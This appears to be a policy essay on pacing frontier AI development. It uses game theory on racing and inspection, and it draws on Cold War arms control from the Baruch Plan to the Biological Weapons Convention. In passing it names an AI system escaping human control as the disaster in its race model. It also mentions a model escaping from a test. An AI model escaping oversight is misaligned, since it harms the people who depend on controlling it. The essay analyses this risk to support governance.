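Some people who build frontier models also support restraint. In July 2026, employees of AI companies argued for pacing development in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive there, put the chance of this above 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

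Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days later. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for others, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Amodei published a second essay on the subject in November.

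Critics suspect that leading companies have a selfish reason to ask for binding limits. If everyone slows down together, the leaders stay ahead and have longer to earn money from the models they already sell. In most industries, an agreement among competitors to delay new products would look like a cartel.

One answer is that limits on frontier AI apply first to the leading developers. A ceiling on capability would hold back the leader most, since a rival two generations behind could keep catching up, whereas a rule that slowed everyone by the same proportion would preserve the leader's advantage. Employees who ask for a slower pace may also be risking their jobs and the value of their shares.

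The warnings could be true even if they serve the companies' interests. A better test is which constraints the companies accept before their competitors have to. Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators is a small point in its favour, but the company could withdraw that promise. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* noted that neither Amodei nor Altman joined the 2025 call for binding red lines. The accusation of self-interest would be much weaker if both supported a law that let government inspectors delay Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

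### Rules without the countries that build the models

The main objection to a coalition of middle powers is that its rules would apply where hardly anyone builds frontier models. If Norway, Kenya and Singapore ban an untested model, a company in California can still train it, and an attacker anywhere can still use it against them. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, the British government used this argument when it rejected proposals for an emergency power to switch off AI models, saying that blocking them in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere.

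Access to rich markets gives the coalition some influence over foreign developers. The European Union can already fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Those rules include requirements to test the most powerful models and report serious incidents. An American company would often find it simpler to use one set of tests everywhere than to keep a separate European procedure.

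Closing a market also hurts the country that closes it. A German carmaker that lost access to the best coding models would soon complain to its government, and would complain more forcefully as the models improved. Some companies have already shown that they will forgo a market. In 2024 Meta withheld new models from the European Union, citing what it called an unpredictable regulatory environment. The United States may also retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

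Rules on sales also don't cover models that a company never sells. An AI system that designs its own successor inside a laboratory may be the most dangerous kind, and a company could develop one without any European customers. The coalition could refuse all products from a company that would not open its internal work to inspection, but this would cause a much bigger trade dispute than refusing a single model.

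Controls on the chip supply chain could reach further, because every developer needs advanced chips. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the circuits of the most advanced chips, and Zeiss in Germany makes the machines' mirrors. Both countries signed the September statement. Chipmakers such as TSMC in Taiwan also depend on ASML for spare parts and maintenance, so in theory the Dutch government could make supplies conditional on an agreement about how customers use the chips.

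This would be slow and very risky. Chips already in data centres would keep working for years. ASML builds its light sources in San Diego, and the United States could cut off those and other American parts in retaliation. The Netherlands also relies on the United States for its defence. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which dominate other steps in making advanced chips, did not sign the statement.

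A new embargo would also hurt the American developers who buy TSMC's chips much more than it would hurt Chinese companies. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, so Chinese companies have already had to manage without them. To treat both sides equally, the coalition would have to extend the restrictions to the older ASML machines that Chinese factories use, which would put it in a dispute with both great powers.

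The coalition could probably change how companies test and document the models they sell, but it could not stop the United States or China from training more powerful models. The coalition might make a later agreement easier by working out tests and definitions that Washington and Beijing could adopt. States have made treaties without great powers before, and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer restricted trade with countries that did not join.

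The G20 gives the signatories another, less dangerous source of influence. Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Türkiye and the European Union can object to a weak draft of the Manchester Compact just as the United States can object to a strong one. If they insisted on mandatory testing, Burnham might have to choose between their version and a text that Trump would sign.

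## Why competing powers refuse binding limits

American officials say that limits on frontier AI would help China, and Chinese officials suspect that limits would preserve an American lead. Either could be right about a badly drafted treaty. But rival governments also reject limits that would benefit both, and did so long before AI. Coe and Vaynman point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that the world spent about 2.2% of its output on armed forces in 2016, although rivals could in principle have negotiated the same outcomes without the expense.

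Fearon (1995) asked the same question about war in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Fighting harms both sides whoever wins, so some settlement should exist that both prefer, and an explanation of war has to show what stops them from reaching it. Fearon's answers apply to AI too.

### A race with a risk of disaster

In a simple model, two states each choose whether to hold back on frontier AI or race ahead. A state that becomes the sole leader gains 10. If neither gets ahead, each gains 5. If there is a disaster, such as an AI system escaping human control, both lose 20, whoever caused it. The numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters.

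Suppose the chance of disaster is 10% if one side races and 20% if both do. A state that races alone gains 10 but has a 10% chance of losing 20, so it can expect 8. The state that held back gains nothing and faces the same risk, so it can expect −2. If both race, each gains 5 but has a 20% chance of losing 20, so each can expect 1. If both hold back, each gets 5. Racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, because 8 is more than 5 and 1 is more than −2. Both sides therefore race and end up with 1, although both would have preferred 5. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

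Now suppose the chances are 30% and 50%. Racing alone yields only 4, so a state that expects its rival to hold back will hold back too. A state that expects its rival to race will also race, because racing then yields −5 and holding back yields −6. This is a "stag hunt", named after a hunt that succeeds only if every hunter stays at his post. Each state will hold back only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

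| Chance of disaster if one side races / both race | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% / 0% | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 5% / 10% | 5 | 9 | 3 | −1 |
| 10% / 20% | 5 | 8 | 1 | −2 |
| 30% / 50% | 5 | 4 | −5 | −6 |

The prizes are the same in every row of the table, so two governments could agree entirely about the value of AI and still face different problems because they disagree about the risk. Their beliefs about risk also affect how a negotiator can help. If both governments accept the level of risk in the bottom row, the negotiator mainly has to reassure each that the other will hold back. Fearon thinks two states should be able to solve a stag hunt by talking. It may be a little harder than that, because a state that secretly planned to race would also want its rival to hold back, and would make the same promises.

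If both sides believe the 10% and 20% figures, each would cheat even if it fully trusted the other, so reassurance won't work and they need a way to detect cheating. If a government sees no risk at all, the top row applies, and mutual restraint is no better for it than mutual racing. If Trump literally believes that worries about AI are a hoax, he would see nothing to gain from an agreement.

Suppose one government believes the 10% and 20% figures and its rival believes 30% and 50%. The optimistic government races whatever its rival does. The pessimistic one expects this and races too, although it considers the result terrible, so it takes only one optimistic government to start a race. With these prizes, racing alone stops being attractive once a government puts the risk from a single racer above 25%. Evidence that changed an optimistic government's mind, such as results from joint testing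 of models, could help an agreement more than careful drafting.

Jervis (1978) concluded more generally from the prisoner's dilemma that cooperation is more likely when states lose little by being exploited and gain little by exploiting others, when they gain a lot from mutual cooperation and lose a lot if it fails, and when each expects the other to cooperate. A higher risk of disaster helps in some of these ways, but it also increases the loss from being exploited. In the table, the state that holds back alone gets 0 in the top row and −6 in the bottom row.

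### Detection and the danger of inspection

With the same 10% and 20% figures, if both states have agreed to hold back and one cheats, the cheat gets 8 if the other state doesn't find out in time. If the other state does find out in time, it starts racing as well, and the cheat gets 1. If *d* is the chance of being found out in time, the expected value of cheating is 8(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 8 − 7*d*. That is less than the 5 from keeping the agreement only if *d* is greater than 3/7, about 43%.

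So inspectors don't need to catch every violation. But governments that think the danger is small need better detection, because cheating tempts them more. At 5% and 10% the threshold rises to two thirds. How early inspectors discover the violation also matters a great deal. If the cheat already had a big enough lead to keep a payoff of 4 after discovery, *d* would have to exceed 75%. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so an inspection report that took a year to agree might be of little use.

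A state could in theory raise the chance of detection, *d*, as high as necessary by letting inspectors go anywhere, but Coe and Vaynman argue that the main obstacle to arms control is what else the inspectors would learn. An agreement has to let one side see that the other is complying while leaving the inspected side secure. For example, two states might need a 43% chance of detection when the most inspection either could safely accept gives only 30%. No level of inspection would then work, even if both governments sincerely wanted the agreement.

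This happened in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed inspections of his palaces and of the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons to hide, and this misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 war.

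The same difficulty helps explain why the great powers limited battleships between the world wars but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in plain view, so spies could count them. Checking armies and air forces would have required inspectors, and Britain didn't want them to discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. It reached a treaty with the Soviet Union only after both sides had settled for narrower inspections.

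Coe and Vaynman found the problem in all three settings they studied, which together account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. It is clearly common, but three settings can't show how often it was decisive. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues instead that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the international order while its rivals want to upset it. That is too strong, since the Soviet Union also wanted to upset the order and still signed arms control treaties. With good enough monitoring, a state doesn't have to trust its rival's intentions. But aims do affect whether talks begin, and Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, treats that political question as one to settle before the technical problem of proving compliance.

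Inspections are unusually likely to expose secrets in AI. An inspector looking for a forbidden model might need to see the training code, which is also what a competitor would most like to steal. The data centre being inspected may also do work for an intelligence agency. Some limits would expose much less. For instance, a developer could report that a model escaped from a test without explaining how the model was trained.

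Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect both sides and reveal only whether each was complying. Both sides would have to trust it to report violations and to keep everything else secret. After what happened in Iraq, Beijing would probably question whether it could trust an inspector from any country that shares intelligence with Washington.

A country's openness also affects whether it will accept inspections. A country with a free press is easier to monitor from outside, so it has less to lose from formal inspections and more to gain from inspecting a closed rival. During the Cold War, the United States usually pressed for inspections and the Soviet Union usually resisted them. The United States and China may well divide the same way over AI, if they ever negotiate inspections.

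### Civilian and military uses

Inspectors also have to be able to recognise a violation, which is difficult with dual-use technology, meaning technology with both civilian and military applications. Nearly all technology is dual-use to some extent, including ships, so this alone doesn't determine whether an agreement is possible. That depends more on how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use, and on how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If military and civilian versions look alike, inspectors have to examine them closely, and when the technology is also in wide use, close examination will expose many unrelated secrets.

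Nuclear technology has only one of these problems. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors need to go inside. But there are few such plants, and inspecting them reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft, so many governments have agreed to inspections.

Space technology developed both problems. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and by the 1980s satellites served ordinary military forces and many industries. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to agree on limits to anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time.

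AI seems to resemble satellites more than uranium because its military and civilian uses are hard to separate. The same model can find security flaws for a bank or for an attacker, and armies, hospitals and software companies may all use versions of it. An agreement that limited only military AI would therefore be very hard to check.

A limit on frontier training is more promising because it applies whatever the model is for, and because training on that scale needs large data centres that use a great deal of electricity. But the limit would also restrict medical and scientific models. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the 1930s, when the great powers could have made limits on armies easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. No government would have agreed to that. Capping frontier models would be a smaller sacrifice, since people could keep using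 the models they already have, but the sacrifice would grow if later models turned out to be much more useful.

Governments could also ban certain uses of AI without restricting the technology itself, for example by agreeing not to use it to attack each other's power grids. They could often detect a breach without inspecting anyone's laboratory, although it can be hard to prove who carried out an attack. However, they would discover the breach only after the damage had been done.

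### The fear that a rival gains more

A government may refuse a deal that benefits it because the deal benefits its rival more. The rival could use the extra wealth or knowledge to threaten it later, and no authority above states would step in. Political scientists call this the problem of relative gains. It is central to the realist school of international relations, which Joseph Grieco defended in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) against writers who were more hopeful about international institutions.

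The idea can be expressed simply as a state's own gain minus some multiple, *k*, of the amount by which its rival gains more. Suppose the United States would gain 3 from an AI agreement and China would gain 5. If *k* is 1, the United States values the agreement at 3 − 2 = 1 and accepts it. If *k* is 2, it values the agreement at 3 − 4 = −1 and refuses.

Even a slight concern about relative gains can undermine cooperation in the stag hunt described above. At 30% and 50%, a state that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets −6, which puts it 10 ahead. Racing alone is then worth 4 + 10*k*, while mutual restraint is still worth 5. Once *k* exceeds 0.1, both states again have a reason to cheat, and reassurance is no longer enough to prevent it. The disaster deters them less than it should because it hurts both sides equally, so it doesn't change who is ahead.

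Scholars dispute how much governments care in practice about whether a partner gains more than they do. Duncan Snidal and Robert Powell each built models in which these relative gains matter a lot under some conditions and little under others. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument, and that Powell had overlooked further reasons for states to care who gains more. Fear of a partner's larger gains seems most reasonable when two powers are far ahead of everyone else. With many competitors, a state that refuses every deal in which a partner gains more will fall behind the states that cooperate. Frontier AI has two leading countries, so it is close to the case in which realists are most likely to be right.

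A desire for advantage doesn't always prevent agreement. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) describes three reasons for negotiating: to disarm, to make relations more stable and to gain an advantage. It shows how the Nixon administration combined them when it negotiated the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. The United States and China could likewise sign the same AI agreement if each privately believed it would gain an advantage over the other. Such an agreement would be most at risk when one of them discovered it had been wrong about that advantage.

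### Promises that a stronger state would break

Even a fair and fully monitored agreement can fail if one side expects to become much stronger. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. It arises when both sides would benefit from a bargain, but one of them will later have a reason to break it and nobody can force it to comply.

His model of preventive war shows how this works. Suppose a declining state and a rising one dispute something worth 1 a year, and each values next year's benefits at 90% of this year's, so permanent control is worth 10. The states are evenly matched today, so the declining state has a 50% chance of winning a war. Fighting would reduce its payoff by 1, so it can expect 4 from fighting now. A permanent even split would give it 5.

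But by next year, the rising state's chance of winning a war will have grown from 50% to 70%. The declining state could then expect only 2 from fighting, so the rising state could take 80% of the benefits every year without provoking a war. Even if the rising state conceded everything in the first year, the declining state would get only 2.8 in total, so it does better to fight at once. Both states would prefer an even split to war, and the rising state would gladly promise one, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger.

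Neither state in this model is mistaken about the other's motives. The declining state fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it expects no invasion. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive lead in AI within two years would be in a similar position. The rival might promise to share the benefits, and perhaps mean it, but the promise would be worth less once the rival had the lead.

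*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to superintelligence. It concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it. This is possible, but the argument is strongest if leaders can foresee a lead and agree that it will be decisive. By attacking, they would take an enormous risk against a nuclear-armed opponent, based on a forecast that experts dispute.

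Two states can still reach a bargain if they believe AI has a single prize. They can share the income from something they can't divide, or one can compensate the other for giving it up. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over an indivisible prize are really commitment problems. On that view, the difficulty with superintelligence would be that the state controlling it could stop sharing.

As a partial remedy, Fearon mentions that a rising state can make itself less threatening by giving up some of the sources of its new strength. European states used to do this when one gained territory and let others take compensating gains. The equivalent in AI might be to let a rival buy advanced chips or use the best models. This would be hard to defend in Congress, which would see the American government deliberately reducing its own lead.

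### What a two-player model leaves out

The numerical example treats each country as a single decision-maker, but several developers on each side would have to comply with the agreement. If five companies each had an independent 90% chance of complying, the chance that all five complied would be 59%. A few unreliable companies could therefore undermine an agreement that both governments intended to keep.

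Companies also have their own interests. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other as well as with Alibaba, and would continue to do so even if China stopped. An American president can't simply choose to "hold back" the way the example assumes, because the government would first have to control its own developers by law. They would lobby against the law or look for ways around it. The chance of disaster may also depend more on how carefully a company works than on whether it is racing.

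The United States and China start from different positions. Suppose the leader gets 7 and the follower 3 when both hold back, and each gets the same share minus the expected loss from disaster when both race. If the risk of disaster is 10% when one country races and 20% when both do, the leader ends up with 3 and the follower with −1 when both race. If either could still win the whole prize by racing alone, a 20% chance of detection would deter the leader, but it would take a chance of about 56% to deter the follower. The United States would then want China to accept much closer inspection than it accepted itself, and Beijing could hardly present that at home as an equal agreement.

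Leaders also choose more than once whether to race or hold back. Suppose both sides hold back every year until one races, after which both race every year. The side that races first gets 8 that year and 1 each year after, instead of 5 every year. Holding back is better for a leader who values a gain next year at more than 3/7 of the same gain this year. A president who expects to leave office in January 2029 may care much less about the years after that, and a company that needs to raise money by the spring may care much less about what happens later.

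Repeated dealings encourage cooperation only if a state that is cheated can retaliate later. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Whoever is shot can't retaliate. If a lead in AI were permanent, the state that held back would be in much the same position, so the willingness to accept limits depends heavily on whether leaders believe a lead would be permanent.

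### Whether leaders see a single winner

Some critics think the AI race is partly a product of the way people talk about it. Many people benefit from calling it a race. An American company can use the Chinese threat to ask for lighter regulation and faster permits for data centres, and a Chinese company can use American chip controls to ask for subsidies. The fear of falling behind can also be mistaken. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, but the United States was actually ahead.

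This criticism is strongest if the risks are high and both sides know it. They are then in a stag hunt, where each side acts on what it expects the other to do, so speeches about winning can start a race that neither wanted. Better language would help much less if the risks were moderate, because each side would then gain by racing even if it was sure the other would hold back.

American leaders talk as if there will be one winner. The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race* and compared the contest to the space race. Trump has predicted that there will probably be no second place.

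Trump's actions fit this belief less well. He agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, and it would be very strange to help a rival win a contest in which second place is worth nothing. The comparison with the space race also fits it poorly, since the Soviet Union lost the race to the Moon and remained a superpower. Trump may think of AI more as a trade contest, in which the winner makes the most money, or he may believe the American lead is large enough to survive the sales.

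Chinese leaders say much less about a final victory. China's AI Plus plan of August 2025 is mainly about getting industry and public services to use AI, with a target of more than 70% uptake of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027. Chinese developers also release many of their models for free, which would be an odd way to pursue a single prize.

This is only moderate evidence about what Xi believes. A country that is behind has good reasons to deny that the leading country will take everything, and to give its models away to attract users. China is also spending heavily on its own chips, which it would want whether it was racing for superintelligence or just protecting itself from American export controls. An American official who assumed the worst could interpret all of this as part of a secret race, and a Chinese official could interpret Trump's speeches the same way.

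## What earlier agreements on dangerous technologies show

Throughout the Cold War, American and Soviet leaders suspected each other of secretly racing to build weapons. They still agreed to limit nuclear tests, the spread of nuclear weapons, and biological and chemical weapons. Some of these agreements worked far better than others, and the first attempt to reach one failed. The cases differ in what the powers feared, what obstacles they faced, what removed those obstacles, if anything did, and how much other countries mattered.

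### The Baruch Plan and the order of steps

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Many American officials thought the country needed them to protect Europe from the much larger Soviet army. Soviet leaders feared a lasting American monopoly and didn't want foreign inspectors in their country.

That March, a State Department committee proposed in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report that a UN authority should own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help to make a bomb. The committee thought inspection alone could not control atomic energy. The authority would spread the plants among several countries, so that no single country would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021).

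Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the official American version to the UN on 14 June 1946. The report had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of Moscow, according to a history by OSTI, the US energy department's information office. Baruch added punishments that no country could veto. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), also made the order of steps explicit. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after countries had agreed on "an adequate system for control" and put it into operation.

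Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order five days later. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. Committees under the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto, would oversee the agreement, and each country would punish violators under its own laws.

Each side's plan required the other to take the bigger risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would begin by revealing its uranium deposits, and the United States could then abandon the plan and keep both its bombs and the new information. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets' only two cards were their secrets about uranium and about their scientific progress, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to go ahead. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would give up its bombs before anyone could check what Soviet scientists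 were building.

Soviet cables suggest that Moscow later softened its position, at least formally. The historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, describes a letter of October 1946 from Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientist advising the Soviet delegation. Skobeltsyn warned that his country looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. On 9 November Stalin approved a proposal for special inspection bodies under the Security Council. But in August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

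The UN commission adopted Baruch's proposals on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council, so they went no further. The eight other countries that voted with the United States and Britain could offer nothing that would persuade either superpower to make the first concession. Britain had helped to propose the commission, but it was also restarting its own bomb programme, and it tested a weapon in 1952.

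Zaidi and Dafoe think better drafting would not have saved the plan, because it had several fatal problems. One was American overconfidence. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, believed the Soviet Union lacked enough high-grade uranium to build a bomb soon, and many officials expected the American monopoly to last for years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

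An AI agreement could easily repeat Baruch's mistake. If inspectors began by counting the chips in Chinese data centres while American companies kept their best models, Beijing would be in the position Wallace described. Simultaneous steps would be fairer but hard to design, because the two sides would be giving up different things. The United States could rebuild a bomb it had given up, but a country that had revealed a secret could not make it secret again.

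### The test ban and Macmillan's part in it

The next serious negotiation was about testing nuclear bombs, a much narrower subject than owning them. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified documents (Burr and Montford, 2003). Fallout from an American test in 1954 hit the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. An American official interviewed for ADST (2016), an archive of diplomats' recollections, remembered big demonstrations against testing, "especially in England".

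American generals feared that they would lose their lead if testing stopped, and that the Soviet Union would secretly go on testing underground. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Both governments also worried about new nuclear powers, mainly China for the Americans and West Germany for the Soviets.

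Small underground nuclear tests were hard to identify because they look like earthquakes on a seismograph. In 1958 scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Within months, US Air Force data suggested that the problem was much harder and would need more inspections, but the Air Force had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union. Soviet negotiators correctly challenged its figures, but the work was so secret that the Americans took several years to find the error.

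The negotiators therefore argued about how often inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The United States at first wanted about 20 inspections a year, then eight to ten, then seven. The Soviet Union offered three, withdrew the offer in late 1961, and offered two or three in December 1962.

Some of the gap came from a misunderstanding. Khrushchev thought Arthur Dean, an American negotiator, had offered between two and four inspections. In a letter published by the American Presidency Project, John F. Kennedy replied that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had added to the confusion. In *Letter from Macmillan to President Kennedy, March 16* (1963), he wrote that he had "casually mentioned" figures from twelve down to three on a visit to Moscow in 1959, and complained that Khrushchev had treated them as a British proposal ever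 since.

Macmillan also considered how much the difference between three and seven inspections mattered. He assumed about 25 unidentified tremors a year. If one was a test, and inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test when they visited its site, seven inspections would give a 28% chance of finding it and three a 12% chance. But a military programme would probably need several tests. If five of the 25 were tests, the chance of catching at least one would be 84% with seven inspections and about 50% with three. Seven inspections would have been better, but three might have been enough to deter a series of tests.

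In the talks on a comprehensive nuclear test ban, Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five on-site inspections a year, but he needed two thirds of the Senate, and the military chiefs could have blocked ratification by testifying against the treaty. Khrushchev would not accept more than three.

Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union reached agreement in 1963 by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. Other countries could detect explosions in the atmosphere, underwater and in space without entering Soviet territory, so the treaty no longer needed on-site inspections, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. John McCone, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, had suggested this approach in January 1959, but the secretary of state rejected it as politically impossible because Moscow could then blame Washington for the failure of the talks. Eisenhower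 offered a version of it that April, and Khrushchev turned it down.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both the United States and the Soviet Union, and by 1963 the Soviet Union was quarrelling openly with China. On 10 June 1963 Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech that Khrushchev called the best by any president since Roosevelt.

Macmillan did much to bring about the talks. In January 1963, he heard that the Americans and Soviets were meeting without him and asked to take part (*Message from Prime Minister Macmillan to President Kennedy, January 13*). Kennedy agreed. In his March letter, Macmillan urged Kennedy to send Khrushchev an emissary, suggesting Averell Harriman or Kennedy's brother Robert. He also wanted to combine the test ban with an agreement against spreading nuclear weapons, which would appeal to Moscow because it feared Germany.

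Kennedy and Macmillan took up both ideas in a joint letter to Khrushchev on 15 April, printed in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963). They offered to send "very senior representatives" to Moscow. According to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, the talks made little progress until Khrushchev accepted the offer. Harriman went for the United States and Lord Hailsham for Britain, and the three governments signed the treaty on 5 August.

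The letters show that Macmillan was persistent and had good ideas about procedure, but not that he changed Khrushchev's mind on substance. His own attempt to settle on about five inspections failed. He was not a neutral go-between, since Britain tested its own bombs, and in 1958 Eisenhower agreed to share American weapon designs partly to make sure that Britain joined a pause in testing. *The Search for a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a chapter in a history of Kennedy and Macmillan, calls his role "paradoxical" because he was also fighting to keep a British nuclear force. Britain had a seat in the talks because it had the bomb and because Kennedy trusted Macmillan. Burnham has no British frontier developer to give him a similar place in talks on AI.

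The treaty ended most atmospheric testing and the fallout from it, but it did little to slow the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out well over a thousand more tests underground. In the view of the historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by Nuclear Museum, the treaty nevertheless helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. France and China never signed it. China exploded its first bomb in 1964 and conducted 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980.

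A similar AI agreement would cover only what outsiders can observe, such as released models and attacks on other countries' networks. The United States and China might sign it. But it would leave out models that companies use only internally, and companies might do more of their riskiest work in private.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

In March 1963 Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Preventing this was a rare shared interest for the United States and the Soviet Union. Ireland had proposed a treaty in 1958, and the UN General Assembly unanimously endorsed an Irish resolution on the subject in 1961.

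The main obstacle to agreement between the superpowers was an American plan for a NATO nuclear fleet with mixed crews. Soviet leaders thought it would give West Germany some control over the use of nuclear weapons. The United States dropped the plan in the mid-1960s, and the two governments presented identical drafts of a treaty in August 1967.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids all other members from having them. In return, the five promise to negotiate on disarmament "in good faith", and all members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

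During negotiations over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, West Germany, Japan and others feared that inspectors would steal commercial secrets and that their own nuclear industries would bear costs that American and British ones escaped. In December 1967 the United States and then Britain offered to open their civilian plants to the same inspectors. The treaty didn't require this, and inspecting a country that already had bombs would prove little, but the offer made the treaty easier for others to accept.

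The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was eleven years old when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, and its inspections developed slowly. At first it checked only reactors and materials that a supplier had sold on condition that they be inspected. From the early 1970s it checked all the nuclear material that a treaty member declared. Its inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements, seal containers and install cameras. They try to notice quickly if about 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a first bomb, goes missing.

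A country could evade this system by not declaring a plant. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a large secret enrichment programme, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. In 1997 the IAEA's members agreed on an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit undeclared places and take environmental samples. More than 140 countries have accepted it, but it remains voluntary.

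Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it in 2003. The treaty probably helped keep the number low, along with American security guarantees and the high cost of building a bomb. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises still have their weapons, and many other members think they have broken their promise to pursue disarmament.

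The same kind of bargain might suit Washington and Beijing, which could agree to keep frontier models from others while continuing to build their own. But China presents itself as the defender of countries without frontier AI, and the worst dangers might come from the two countries that kept the right to build it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports an argument that the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both saw a benefit in restraint. The United States and China haven't reached a comparable understanding about AI.

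### Biological and chemical weapons

Britain started the negotiations that led to the Biological Weapons Convention. Governments had been discussing chemical and biological weapons together, with little progress. In 1968 British diplomats suggested dealing with biological weapons separately, and in July 1969 they presented a draft treaty. Soviet officials objected at first, partly because they suspected that the United States wanted to keep its chemical weapons.

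Richard Nixon improved the prospects for a treaty in November 1969 by unilaterally giving up American biological weapons. His advisers thought the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and might give poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a similar scale. The Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty on biological weapons in March 1971, and countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972.

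The British draft had provided for the UN secretary-general to investigate alleged attacks, but the superpowers dropped this provision. Under the final text, a country that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where Moscow and Washington each have a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked in its military laboratories and in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian research body. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and the convention gave other countries no right to inspect the site. The West learned the scale of the programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted to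 the programme in 1992.

Britain, the United States and Russia then agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits ended within a few years, with Russia's main military laboratories still closed to visitors. Members of the convention also spent over six years negotiating a protocol that would have required declarations and inspections. The United States rejected it in July 2001. American officials argued that it would fail to catch determined cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and of the country's defences against biological attack. Britain and other allies wanted to continue negotiating, but the talks collapsed.

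The American objection had some merit. A laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria in a few weeks with the equipment it uses for vaccines, then sterilise everything before an inspector arrives. But the lack of inspections made it easier for the Soviet Union to run an enormous biological weapons programme for almost twenty years.

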